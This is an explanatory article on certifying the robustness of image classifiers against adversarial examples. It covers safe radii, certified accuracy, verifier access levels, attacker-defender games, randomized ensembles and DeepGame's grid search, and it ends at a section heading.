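# Neural network robustness verification and the information available to the verifier

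## What does it mean to certify that an image classifier is robust?

Neural network robustness verification uses mathematical proof to show that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. A classifier can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still change its label when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Testing finds some of these failures but cannot rule out the rest, because even a single picture has more slight variants than anyone could try. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that none of these variants changes the label. If it succeeds, it issues a certificate, which guarantees that no change within a stated set alters the label. How much a verifier can prove depends on its access to the network. Some verifiers can analyse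 the network's computation using its weights, the numbers set by training, while others can only submit pictures and read the outputs.

### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes as input a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. The network computes one score per class from this list and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If the input changes, the prediction stays the same as long as the originally predicted class still has a positive margin.

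Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, describe a network trained on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs. The network correctly labelled one image "go right or straight", but after a few pixels were changed, it labelled the image "go left or straight". The Euclidean distance between the two images was 0.88, less than the distance of 1 produced by switching one colour channel of one pixel from fully off to fully on. The altered image is an adversarial example, an input close to a given one that the classifier labels differently. Wu and colleagues concede that the case is somewhat artificial, since a car's controller would also use other sensors.

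The subject began as a security question. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit two groups, led by Biggio and by Szegedy, with discovering the weakness independently. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples". In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date both results to 2013 and trace the idea back to attacks on spam filters in 2004. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a one-step method that finds adversarial examples with little computation. It computes the gradient, which shows whether raising each input number would increase the network's error, then shifts every number by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases the error. This was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. Brau and colleagues point out that such perturbations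 rarely occur by chance. A classifier can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still have an adversarial example close by.

Real networks have far too many weights to follow by hand. A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, is small enough to solve completely, and it can then serve as a fixed point of comparison between verifiers. Let both inputs be any real numbers. The network uses the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Class A gets the score ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), and class B always gets 0.5. The difference between them is

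m = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5,

and the prediction is A when m is positive and B otherwise. At the input (1, 0) each ReLU term equals 1, so A scores 2 and the margin is 1.5.

### Which changes count as small

A certificate needs an exact perturbation set, the set of changes to an input that it must cover. This is usually a norm ball of radius ε, which contains every input whose distance from the original is at most ε. Three distances are common. The L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the individual changes, the L2 (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L∞ distance is the size of the largest change. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) illustrates the corresponding balls for two-dimensional inputs, which are a diamond, a circle and a square.

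In images these sets differ a great deal. One standard setting is an L∞ ball of radius 8/255, which lets every colour value in the image change at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. This ball is a box, and in an image with 3,072 values its corners lie at a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 from the centre. Another standard setting, an L2 ball of radius 0.5, excludes those corners but allows a single value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times as far as the L∞ ball permits. Neither set contains the other, so a radius is meaningless without its norm. At equal ε, however, the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, which lies inside the L∞ ball, so an L∞ certificate also holds for the other two norms at that ε.

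Norm balls only roughly approximate the changes a person would not notice or care about. Rotating a photograph of a sign by five degrees leaves the sign recognizably the same, but usually moves the pixel values well outside any ball that researchers certify. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) distinguish adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, which concerns blur, rain, changes in brightness and similar accidents. A certificate for a norm ball covers a rainy picture only if that picture happens to lie inside the ball.

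### The safe radius, worked out by hand

A classifier is robust at an input x, for a given ε, if it gives every input within distance ε of x the same label as x. This is a property of one input, and it cannot hold at every input. Any classifier that uses at least two labels has a boundary between them, and for any fixed ε, the classifier is not robust at inputs close enough to that boundary.

The safe radius of an input is its distance to the nearest adversarial example. Wu and colleagues call it the maximum safe radius and define it for one wrong class at a time, so the radius against all wrong classes is the smallest of these. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, uses "critical ε" for the largest perturbation size that is still provably harmless. In theory, this differs from the safe radius by a vanishingly small amount.

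For the two-input network at (1, 0), under the L∞ distance, the radius takes a few lines to find. ReLU(z) is never smaller than z. Replacing each ReLU term by its argument can therefore only lower m:

m ≥ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − 0.5 = 2·x1 − 0.5.

The x2 terms cancel. Inside the square of radius ε around (1, 0), x1 is at least 1 − ε, so m is at least 2(1 − ε) − 0.5 = 1.5 − 2ε. This is positive whenever ε is below 0.75, so no adversarial example lies closer than 0.75 to (1, 0).

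At the point (0.25, 0), both ReLU terms equal 0.25, so m is 0 and the prediction is B. This point is 0.75 from (1, 0). The safe radius at (1, 0) is therefore exactly 0.75. The network is robust there for every ε below 0.75, but not at 0.75 itself, because the ball includes its edge. The L1 and L2 radii are also 0.75 because the nearest adversarial example lies along the x1 axis, though the three radii generally differ. Other inputs to the same network have much smaller safe radii. At (0.26, 0), the prediction is still A, but the margin is 0.02 and the safe radius is only 0.01.

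### Deciding at a fixed ε, or finding a radius

The verification problem has two standard forms. In the first, ε is fixed and the verifier must decide whether the classifier is robust at x for that ε. This amounts to finding the minimum, over the ball, of the original class's score minus the highest rival score. If the minimum is positive, the label cannot change. In the two-input network, the minimum around (1, 0) is 1.5 − 2ε for any ε up to 1, because the point (1 − ε, 0) attains the bound derived above. The network is therefore robust at ε = 0.5, where the minimum is 0.5, but not at ε = 0.8, where it is −0.1.

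The field's annual competition uses this form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a typical instance as a network, one input image, a threshold ε and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earns nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong result.

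In the second form, the verifier has to return a radius within which the label cannot change, instead of checking a given ε. Brau and colleagues reserve the word "verification" for the first task and "certification" for this one, though others use the words more loosely. The radius need not be the largest possible. At (1, 0), for example, a certificate of 0.1 is valid but weak.

Bisection turns a solver for the first form into a solver for the second. Suppose we know that the safe radius at (1, 0) lies between 0 and 1, and our verifier always decides correctly. It proves robustness at ε = 0.5, finds a counterexample at 0.75, then proves robustness at 0.625 and 0.6875. After these four calls, the safe radius must lie between 0.6875 and 0.75, and each further call halves that interval. In practice some calls never finish, so Bosman and colleagues run several values of ε in parallel and stop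 the calls that an early result has made redundant. Where calls time out or run out of memory, a gap remains between the largest ε proved safe and the smallest ε proved unsafe.

### Attacks and proofs

In the hand calculation, the inequality proved a lower bound on the safe radius. The successful attack at (0.25, 0) gave an upper bound, since the nearest adversarial example cannot be further away than one already found. Li and colleagues describe attack and verification as approaching the same quantity from two sides. The two bounds are equal in the toy network, but for a large image classifier they often differ, and the true radius lies somewhere between them.

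A failed attack gives no lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose an attack on the two-input network starts from (1, 0) and changes only x2. The margin stays at exactly 1.5 while x2 is between −1 and 1, and rises beyond that range. The attack therefore fails at every radius, however long it runs, even though there is an adversarial example at distance 0.75. The one-step gradient recipe finds it. The gradient of m at (1, 0) is (2, 0), so the recipe lowers x1 and leaves x2 unchanged, and a step of 0.75 reaches (0.25, 0). This works because the network has a simple shape near (1, 0). On real networks, a gradient step may miss adversarial examples.

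A counterexample is also easier for other people to check than a claim of robustness. Anyone who can run the network can check a counterexample by feeding it in once. A claim of robustness covers infinitely many inputs, so checking it means following the argument. The competition has a rule that reflects this difference. As Ladner and colleagues explain, when tools return conflicting results, the tool that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

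*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that in logic, a proof method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A sound verifier therefore never calls an input robust when it is not, and a complete verifier, given enough time, decides every case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A sound verifier that returned "unknown" for the two-input network at ε = 0.6 would be incomplete, because a proof exists. When an incomplete verifier fails to certify an image, the user cannot tell whether an adversarial example exists or the method was too coarse.

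Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so many verifiers are sound but not complete. Some also relax soundness in a controlled way. Li and colleagues call a verifier probabilistic if, whenever an adversarial example exists, it withholds the certificate with at least a stated probability, such as 99.9%. This probability is over the verifier's own random choices, so the guarantee is much stronger than a claim that 99.9% of the images in the ball are safe.

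### From one image to a test set

Users of a classifier usually want one figure for the whole model. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly and is robust at that input. At ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. It is usually infeasible to compute exactly for a large network, so researchers report substitutes on a finite set of test images. Accuracy under attack is the share of these images that stay correctly labelled under the chosen attacks, and it can only overestimate robust accuracy on the test set. Certified accuracy is the share that the classifier labels correctly and the verifier certifies at radius ε. If the verifier is sound, certified accuracy can only underestimate robust accuracy on the test set.

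*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every entry. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, correctly labels 93.6% of test images when they are unaltered and 75.28% when they are attacked within an L∞ ball of radius 8/255. The leaderboard calls the second figure robust accuracy, but it is an upper bound on the share of test images for which the model is robust at that radius. A better attack could lower it.

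A classifier's certified accuracy could be far lower than its accuracy under attack. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that adversarial training, which trains networks on adversarial examples, makes them resist attacks well, but verifiers fail to certify them in reasonable time. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that adversarial training reduces the error on the worst inputs an attack has found, which underestimates the worst-case error, whereas certified training reduces a provable overestimate of it. Certified training produces networks that are easier to verify but often less accurate on ordinary images. When accuracy under attack is high and certified accuracy is low, we can't tell from those two numbers alone whether better attacks or better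 proofs would close the gap.

Using a single radius also has a drawback that Bosman and colleagues point out: two networks can have similar robust accuracy at the chosen ε even if images barely pass on one and pass by a wide margin on the other. They estimated the critical ε of each image for twelve classifiers of handwritten digits. For eleven of the twelve, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are fairly small and a few are very large. A user who knows the whole distribution can choose ε afterwards, which seems better when there is no principled reason to pick 8/255 or any other value beforehand.

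A certificate of any radius shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If a classifier mistakes a right-turn sign for a left-turn sign, a sound verifier may certify that prediction, which guarantees that slightly altered versions of the picture will get the same wrong label. A classifier that labeled every image "stop sign" would receive certificates of unlimited radius. Certified accuracy also accounts for correctness, which is possible because test images have known labels. Images that arrive once the classifier is in use have no known labels, so their certificates can show only that the predictions are stable.

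### What the verifier knows and what the attacker knows

The hand proof used the formula for m, but many verifiers have much less information. The usual names for the degrees of access come from security research and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines them for the person examining a system. They apply to robustness as follows.

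| Access | What the verifier has | In the two-input network, at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The architecture and the weights | The whole formula for m |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as gradients, activations (the values inside the network) or a sensitivity bound, but not the whole model | For example the gradient (2, 0), or a limit on how fast m can change |
| Black-box with scores | The score of every class, at inputs the verifier chooses | 2 for A and 0.5 for B |
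| Black-box with labels | Only the predicted class, at inputs the verifier chooses | A |

A sensitivity bound, or Lipschitz constant, limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. The divisions between the table's rows are partly convention. Casper and colleagues count a model's output probabilities as grey-box information, whereas Vassilev and colleagues treat both labels and confidence values as ordinary query outputs. The table follows the second usage. For a verifier, the difference between scores and labels matters more than what the access is called, because a score of 2 for A against 0.5 gives some idea of how far A is ahead, which the label alone does not show.

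Vassilev and colleagues apply the same three colours to attackers, which causes confusion because the attacker's knowledge and the verifier's are separate matters. A certificate covers every input in the perturbation set, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether an attacker searches for a harmful input by studying the weights, sending a million queries or guessing. According to Li and colleagues, work on certified robustness mainly addresses white-box attackers, who know the architecture and all the parameters. The verifier's access affects only whether anyone can establish the guarantee.

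The verifier can therefore have much less information about the model than an attacker has. Suppose a hospital buys access to a diagnostic classifier over the internet and wants to know whether it is robust. The hospital's verifier can only send images and read labels, while an employee of the supplier, or someone who has stolen the model file, has the weights. If the hospital runs a black-box attack and finds nothing, it has learned only that this attack failed with this number of queries, which gives no assurance against someone with the weights. It may not give much assurance against an outsider either, who can build adversarial examples on a different model with known weights and try them on the target. This method works often enough that security researchers treat it as a standard threat.

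For every row of the table, a certificate for the two-input network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.7 requires that m be positive at every point with x1 between 0.3 and 1.7 and x2 between −0.7 and 0.7. Checking this with the formula took one inequality. A verifier that sees only the label A at the points it has time to query must rule out a B at every other point in the square.

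## How is robustness a game between attacker and defender?

Researchers write robust training as a game in which a defender chooses the classifier and an attacker chooses the perturbation. Take an input x with correct label y, and let S be the perturbation set. The loss is 1 if the classifier f labels x + δ wrongly and 0 if it labels it correctly. The defender's problem is

min over f of E(x, y) [ max over δ in S of loss(f(x + δ), y) ].

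The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for a change to one picture that makes the classifier err. The expectation E averages the result over all the pictures the classifier will receive, and the defender wants the classifier with the lowest average. That average is one minus the robust accuracy. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) credits this formulation to two groups, one led by Shaham and the other by Madry, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still defines the ideal robust classifier this way.

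### Who moves first

In the formula, the defender moves first, knowing what kind of pictures to expect and how large the perturbations can be, but not what the attacker will do. The attacker then sees the finished classifier, the picture and its correct label before choosing the perturbation δ. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower replies. This order fits security in practice, since a company releases a model once and attackers can study it for as long as they like.

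Swapping the min and the max reverses the order of play. The attacker now commits to a perturbation for every picture without knowing the classifier, and the defender then picks the classifier with the lowest error on the perturbed pictures. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, relate this version to transferable attacks, which have to work on classifiers the attacker has not seen. The defender does at least as well moving second as moving first, so the error in the reversed game is at most the error in the original one.

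Adversarial training approximates the original game by alternately attacking the training pictures and updating the network. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) points out that a new attack may still succeed, because training uses only known ones. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe ordinary defences as rarely more than best responses to particular attacks. A certificate, by contrast, rules out a whole family of attacks.

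A verifier starts work after the defender has fixed the classifier, so only the inner maximum at one input remains. We can measure the attacker's success by the margin, which the attacker wants to make as low as possible. An attack gives an upper bound on the lowest margin, and a proof gives a lower bound. For the two-input network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.5, the failed attack on x2 gives an upper bound of 1.5. A crude verifier that bounds the two ReLU terms separately gives a lower bound of −0.5, because each term can fall to 0 somewhere in the square. These bounds don't determine whether the label can change. The true minimum, from the hand calculation, is 0.5.

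Wu and colleagues search for the attacker's best reply using a different, turn-based game in which both players choose changes to the picture and neither chooses a classifier.

Publishing certificates gives the attacker extra information. Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the certified radius can avoid searching inside it. This saves the attacker effort, but the certificate remains valid.

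### Two classifiers and two perturbations

Suppose the defender also has a mirror image of the two-input network, with margin

m′ = ReLU(2 − x1 + x2) + ReLU(2 − x1 − x2) − 0.5.

At (1, 0) both networks have a margin of 1.5 and predict A, which we take to be correct. Let ε = 0.8. Moving left to (0.2, 0) lowers the first network's margin to −0.1 and raises the mirror network's to 3.1. Moving right to (1.8, 0) does the opposite. No input fools both networks, because the first is wrong only where x1 is at most 0.25 and the mirror network only where x1 is at least 1.75.

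| | Attacker moves left | Attacker moves right |
|---|---|---|
| First network | Wrong | Correct |
| Mirror network | Correct | Wrong |

If the defender commits to one network and the attacker sees which, the attacker wins every time. If the defender instead chooses between the two networks by tossing a fair coin for each picture, and the attacker knows about the coin but not how it landed, either move succeeds half the time. Any other odds are worse for the defender, because if the first network runs with probability q, the attacker wins with probability q by moving left and 1 − q by moving right, and can choose the move with the higher probability.

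An attacker who has to commit first also needs to choose at random. If the defender knew the attack direction, it would choose the network that direction doesn't fool and never err, but a random direction fools each network half the time. When both players choose by tossing fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning strategies that leave the choice to chance. The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, which don't involve chance.

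For a randomized classifier, robustness means expected accuracy, which is the probability of a correct answer under the perturbation that is worst on average. Here it is 50%. An ordinary certificate no longer makes sense at this radius, because the label at (0.2, 0) is A half the time and B the other half.

This defense depends on hiding the draw. An attacker who sees which network will run can pick the matching perturbation, and the expected accuracy drops to zero. In the formula, this moves the maximum over δ inside the average over networks. Retries also help the attacker. If the defender draws afresh for every query, the same perturbed picture succeeds at least once in ten attempts with probability 99.9%. If the defender instead keeps one draw, the attacker can identify the network from a single failed attempt.

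The defender's options also matter. The two margins sum to at least 3 everywhere, so a deterministic classifier that used the sum would always answer A. No attack could fool it at (1, 0), but it would never recognize B. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example with both classes. One class sits at 0 on a line, the other is split equally between −1 and 1, and the attacker can move any point by 1. Under attack, each of two threshold classifiers errs on every point, while choosing between them by coin toss lowers the error rate to 3/4. A deterministic classifier that gave every point the first class's label would do better still, erring only half the time.

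### When an equilibrium exists

Real defenders choose from infinitely many classifiers, so the table does not cover the general case. Pinot and colleagues proved that no pure Nash equilibrium exists in two-class problems where the attacker incurs a small penalty for moving points. The attacker's best reply moves only the points close enough to the boundary to change their label. The defender's best reply to that attack relabels the strip near the boundary, which makes a different attack best.

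They also proved that mixing any deterministic classifier with the best reply to its optimal attack, in suitable proportions, lowers the worst-case error once the penalty is counted. The argument depends on the penalty because without it, the attacker may push every point towards the boundary, even where this achieves nothing, and the result can be a trivial pure equilibrium.

Meunier and colleagues dropped the penalty and let both players randomize. They assumed that the loss is bounded and meets a technical continuity condition, which the 0-or-1 loss satisfies for two-class networks with continuous activations. Under these assumptions, the lowest error the defender can guarantee equals the highest error the attacker can force when committing first. The order of moves therefore doesn't matter, as long as the second player sees the first player's probabilities but not the draw. Approximate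 equilibria always exist, and an exact one exists if the defender chooses from a finite list. They also found that the attacker gains nothing by randomizing when the defender's mixture is fixed, so a verifier can still look for one worst perturbation per picture.

None of this guarantees that the equilibrium error is low or that anyone can find the equilibrium. On CIFAR-10, the mixtures that Meunier and colleagues trained were only a little over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one.

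Later work has not settled when randomness helps. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that replacing a classifier's random noise with a long enough fixed list of noise draws can produce a deterministic classifier with a closely related error under attack. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives a condition under which the best mixture of classifiers beats the best deterministic one, but it studies people who alter their own data to get a favourable decision rather than image attacks.

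### An equilibrium that needs a flat boundary

Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found explicit equilibrium strategies for a narrower game. The attacker and defender simultaneously add perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε to a picture, and the attacker wins if the combined change alters the label assigned by a fixed two-class classifier. The attacker can tailor the perturbation to the picture, but the defender must use the same vector, or the same random distribution of vectors, for every picture. The score comes from a linear approximation of the classifier around each picture, which treats the nearby decision boundary as flat.

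The shortest way across a flat boundary is along the gradient, wherever the defender has shifted the picture. One gradient step of length ε, called the fast gradient method, is therefore a best response to every defence. The defender's best response is to add a vector drawn at random from those that move the largest share of pictures to a safe distance from the boundary. Pal and Vidal call this defence randomized smoothing, but it depends on the classifier and the data, unlike the Gaussian noise usually given that name. The defence doesn't need to be random, since always adding the same one of these vectors works equally well.

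The flatness assumption can fail even in the two-input network. At (0.6, 0.5) the margin is 0.7 and the gradient is (2, 0). A fast gradient step of length 0.45 reaches (0.15, 0.5), where the margin is 0.15 and the label is still A. But (0.25, 0.25), where the margin is 0 and the label is B, is only 0.43 from the starting point. The step misses that point because the second ReLU switches off along the way, which bends the boundary.

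Pal and Vidal's measurements show a similar failure. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Without a defence, the fast gradient method cut its accuracy to 63.0%, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient step and pulls the result back into the ball, cut it to 47.7%. On the linear approximations, the fast gradient method was the stronger attack, with accuracy at 48.3% compared with 85.6% under PGD. The defence raised the real network's accuracy to 95.6% against the fast gradient method but only 75.1% against PGD, so the fast gradient method was not the attacker's best reply.

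In support of their assumption, Pal and Vidal cite plots in which the boundaries of a CIFAR-10 network look almost flat, but each plot shows only two of the 3,072 directions in which an image can change. In the referees' reports released by NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, one referee objected that although the bends take up no volume, the points within ε of a bend might fill much of the space of images. The equilibrium therefore seems to be more an idealization of deep image classifiers than a description of them.

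### Training with two different objectives

Adversarial training also changes the game by replacing the 0-or-1 loss, which jumps between two values and has no useful gradient, with a smooth surrogate. The surrogate is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Robey, Latorre and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) that this substitution removes all guarantees about the robustness of the trained classifier.

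Cross-entropy is a useful surrogate for the defender because, when suitably scaled, it is never below the 0-or-1 loss, so lowering it limits the error. But the attacker wants to cause an error, and raising cross-entropy does not always do that. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 40% and two rivals 30% each, while another gives the correct class 45% and the rivals 50% and 5%. The first has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 against 0.80, so an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy would choose it, even though only the second changes the label.

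Robey and colleagues give the players different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Models trained with their method were about as robust as those trained with standard adversarial training, and they avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on new pictures declines as training continues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument and calls the method's robustness on CIFAR-10 competitive. The stronger theory has therefore not yet made models much more robust. A certificate doesn't depend on this dispute, because the verifier checks whether the label can change, regardless of the loss used in training.

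### Attacking and verifying randomized ensembles

A randomized ensemble is a set of networks from which the defender draws one for each picture. Pinot and colleagues built one from two networks and reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) rebuilt the defence with a small network called ResNet-20 and showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that a better attack removed this advantage. The rebuilt ensemble had 61.1% accuracy under the usual attack but 40.7% under theirs, below the 45.7% of a single adversarially trained network.

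The usual attack follows the gradient of the average loss. In the two-network example, the gradients of the margins at (1, 0) are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which cancel. An attack that starts there never moves, so the measured accuracy is 100% when the true accuracy at ε = 0.8 is 50%. A random starting point would fix this in the toy example, but ten random restarts did not help against the real ensemble. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack instead targets the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if the expected accuracy does not rise.

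In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), the same researchers, Dbouk and Shanbhag, worked out exactly when a mixture of two given classifiers helps. Let η1 and η2 be the classifiers' error rates under attack, and let p be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either classifier but no single perturbation fools both. Mixing helps if and only if p is greater than the difference between η1 and η2. Choosing each classifier with equal probability is then best, and the mixture's error rate under attack is (η1 + η2 − p)/2. In the toy example, η1, η2 and p are all 1, so the error rate is again 1/2.

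Their result also explains why the earlier figures were suspicious. An attacker could always fool the second network in Pinot and colleagues' ensemble, so η2 was 1. The first network's accuracy under attack was below 50%, so no mixture of the two could exceed 50%.

Better-trained ensembles do show gains. With five ResNet-20 networks, Dbouk and Shanbhag raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 41.99% to 47.35%, compared with 45.77% for five networks trained independently. Five equally robust networks could in theory cut the error from 58% to about 12%, but only if no perturbation fooled more than one of them, and in practice examples that fool one network often fool others. The measured accuracies are also upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them, as the collapse of the earlier defence shows.

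Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, sought proofs instead. In their game, the attacker first chooses a distribution over perturbations, and the ensemble then responds with the member that has the lowest average error on a given set of pictures. The ensemble is robust if no attack within ε forces an average error of α or more. By the minimax theorem for finite games, this is true exactly when some mixture of the members keeps the expected error below α against every such attack, though the mixture actually in use may not. The two toy networks meet this definition at ε = 0.8 for every α above 0.5.

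Gross and colleagues call their attacker grey-box because it knows the networks but not how the ensemble chooses among them. Their verifier needs every network's weights, which it translates into constraints for an optimization program. They proved that the verification problem is NP-hard, and they tested the verifier only on small cases. For three networks and four traffic-sign images of 10 by 10 pixels, it proved robustness at an L1 radius of 0.01 in 17 seconds, but at 0.1 it had not finished after two hours. These tests used α = 1, so the proof at 0.01 shows only that no attack within that radius fools all three networks on all four images.

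A defender can also take a vote over many random draws instead of acting on one. *CEAR* (2026) runs an ensemble on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label, a form of randomized smoothing. If that label's estimated probability is safely above one half, the method also returns a radius within which the vote cannot change.

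## How can a two-player search game bound the safe radius?

Once a classifier is trained, finding the nearest adversarial example to a given image is a search problem. Wu and colleagues organize this search as a turn-based game. Player I picks a feature, meaning a block of pixels, and Player II changes one pixel value in that block by a fixed amount τ. They repeat this until the label changes or the image has moved too far from the original. If the players cooperate, the best result they can reach approximates the safe radius. If they compete, the best result measures a different quantity, called feature robustness. The tool that plays the game, DeepGame, gradually lowers an upper bound and raises a lower bound, so a user can stop it at any time and keep both.

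### From a ball to a grid

Any ball around an image contains infinitely many other images, so the game searches only the grid images, in which every pixel value differs from the original by a whole multiple of τ. The finite safe radius is the distance from the original to the nearest adversarial grid image. It is never smaller than the true safe radius, because an adversarial grid image is itself an adversarial example, but it could be much larger if the closest adversarial examples lie between grid images.

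Wu and colleagues limit this error with two facts. Every image lies within half a grid width of some grid image, where the grid width d(k, τ) is the longest distance across one cell of the grid and k names the norm. For an image with n pixel values,

d(1, τ) = nτ, d(2, τ) = √n·τ, d(∞, τ) = τ.

The other fact is that the score of each class c has a Lipschitz constant, Lip(c). At a grid image where the network predicts class y with margin g, Wu and colleagues require that, for every other class c,

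d(k, τ) ≤ 2g / (Lip(y) + Lip(c)).

Within half a grid width of this image, the score of y can fall by at most ½d(k, τ)·Lip(y) and the score of c can rise by at most ½d(k, τ)·Lip(c). Under the condition, these two changes sum to at most g, so the score of c cannot exceed that of y.

Now suppose the nearest adversarial example lies at distance r from the original. Some grid image lies within ½d(k, τ) of it. If that grid image still had the original label, the condition would force the same label on the adversarial example, which is a contradiction. The grid image must therefore be adversarial too, and it is at most r + ½d(k, τ) from the original. This gives the error bound:

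finite safe radius − ½d(k, τ) ≤ safe radius ≤ finite safe radius.

For the two-input network at (1, 0), we use the L∞ distance and τ = 0.1. The score of A changes by at most 2 per unit of L∞ distance and the score of B never changes, so the condition reduces to a margin of at least 0.1. Every grid point out to distance 0.7 meets this condition, because x1 is at least 0.3 there and we found by hand that the margin is never below 2·x1 − 0.5. Each of these 225 points guarantees the label A out to a distance of 0.05 around it, so together they rule out any adversarial example closer than 0.75. At distance 0.8, the grid point (0.2, 0) has a margin of −0.1 and the label B. The finite safe radius is therefore 0.8, and the error bound places the true radius, which is exactly 0.75, between 0.75 and 0.8.

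With such a tight Lipschitz constant, the grid doesn't improve the lower bound here, since dividing the margin of 1.5 at (1, 0) by 2 already gives 0.75. The grid helps when the known constant is loose. If the only known bound were that the margin changes by at most 4 per unit, dividing the margin by 4 would give 0.375. The grid condition would then require a margin of 0.2, which holds at all grid points out to 0.6, so the grid would give a lower bound of 0.65. Halving τ would raise this to 0.725.

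### A gap at the edge of the ball

Wu and colleagues' proof uses a lemma stating that the balls of radius ½d(k, τ) around the grid images inside the search region cover the whole region. This is false near the edge. For example, in two dimensions with the L2 distance, a search radius of 0.9 and τ = 1, the centre is the only grid point in the region because the next ones are at distance 1. The ball around the centre has a radius of about 0.71, so it misses the point (0.9, 0), measured from the centre. Finer grids can have the same problem. With τ = 0.1 and a search radius of 0.99, the point (0.99, 0) is 0.09 from the nearest grid point in the region, but the balls have a radius of only 0.07.

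The gap can contain an adversarial example that the search misses. Suppose the margin at (x1, x2) is 0.8 − x1, which changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The margin at the centre is 0.8, and the condition holds because the grid width of 1.41 is below 1.6. A search of the grid within 0.9 finds no adversarial example, but the label is different at (0.85, 0).

One repair is to search every grid point within the original search radius plus half a grid width, ½d(k, τ). Another is to keep the search as it is and claim safety only out to the search radius minus ½d(k, τ). Without either repair, the error bound still holds because it already allows for half a grid width, but a user who finds no adversarial grid image in a ball can't conclude that the whole ball is safe.

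### Cooperating and competing players

A play ends when the image is adversarial or leaves the search region, and its value is the final image's distance from the original. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, Player II always tries to make the distance to an adversarial example small, while Player I may try to make it small or large. If both players want a small distance, they act as a single attacker who makes each choice in two stages. The successful play with the smallest distance then ends at the nearest adversarial grid image, so the value of the game is the finite safe radius.

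In the two-input network, the two features can be x1 and x2. Starting from (1, 0) with τ = 0.1, cooperating players choose x1 eight times and lower it each time. They reach (0.2, 0), which is labelled B, so the game's value is 0.8. If Player I competes instead, it picks x2 on every turn. Changing only x2 never lowers the margin, so Player II never reaches an input labelled B, and play eventually leaves the search region. By convention, the value is then slightly more than the search radius.

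This competitive value, called feature robustness, measures how large a change an attacker needs when an opponent decides which part of the image the attacker may alter. Wu (2020), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, motivates it with the example of a traffic sign. A driver ignores the sign's surroundings, so ideally a network's answer would also depend on the sign and be hard to change through the background. But Wu found that some well-trained networks were more sensitive to background pixels than to the main object.

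Only a lower bound from the cooperative game can certify an image. A high feature robustness cannot, because real attackers choose for themselves which pixels to change. In the two-input example, feature robustness exceeds every search radius, although there is an adversarial example at distance 0.75.

### Random play for the upper bound, ordered search for the lower

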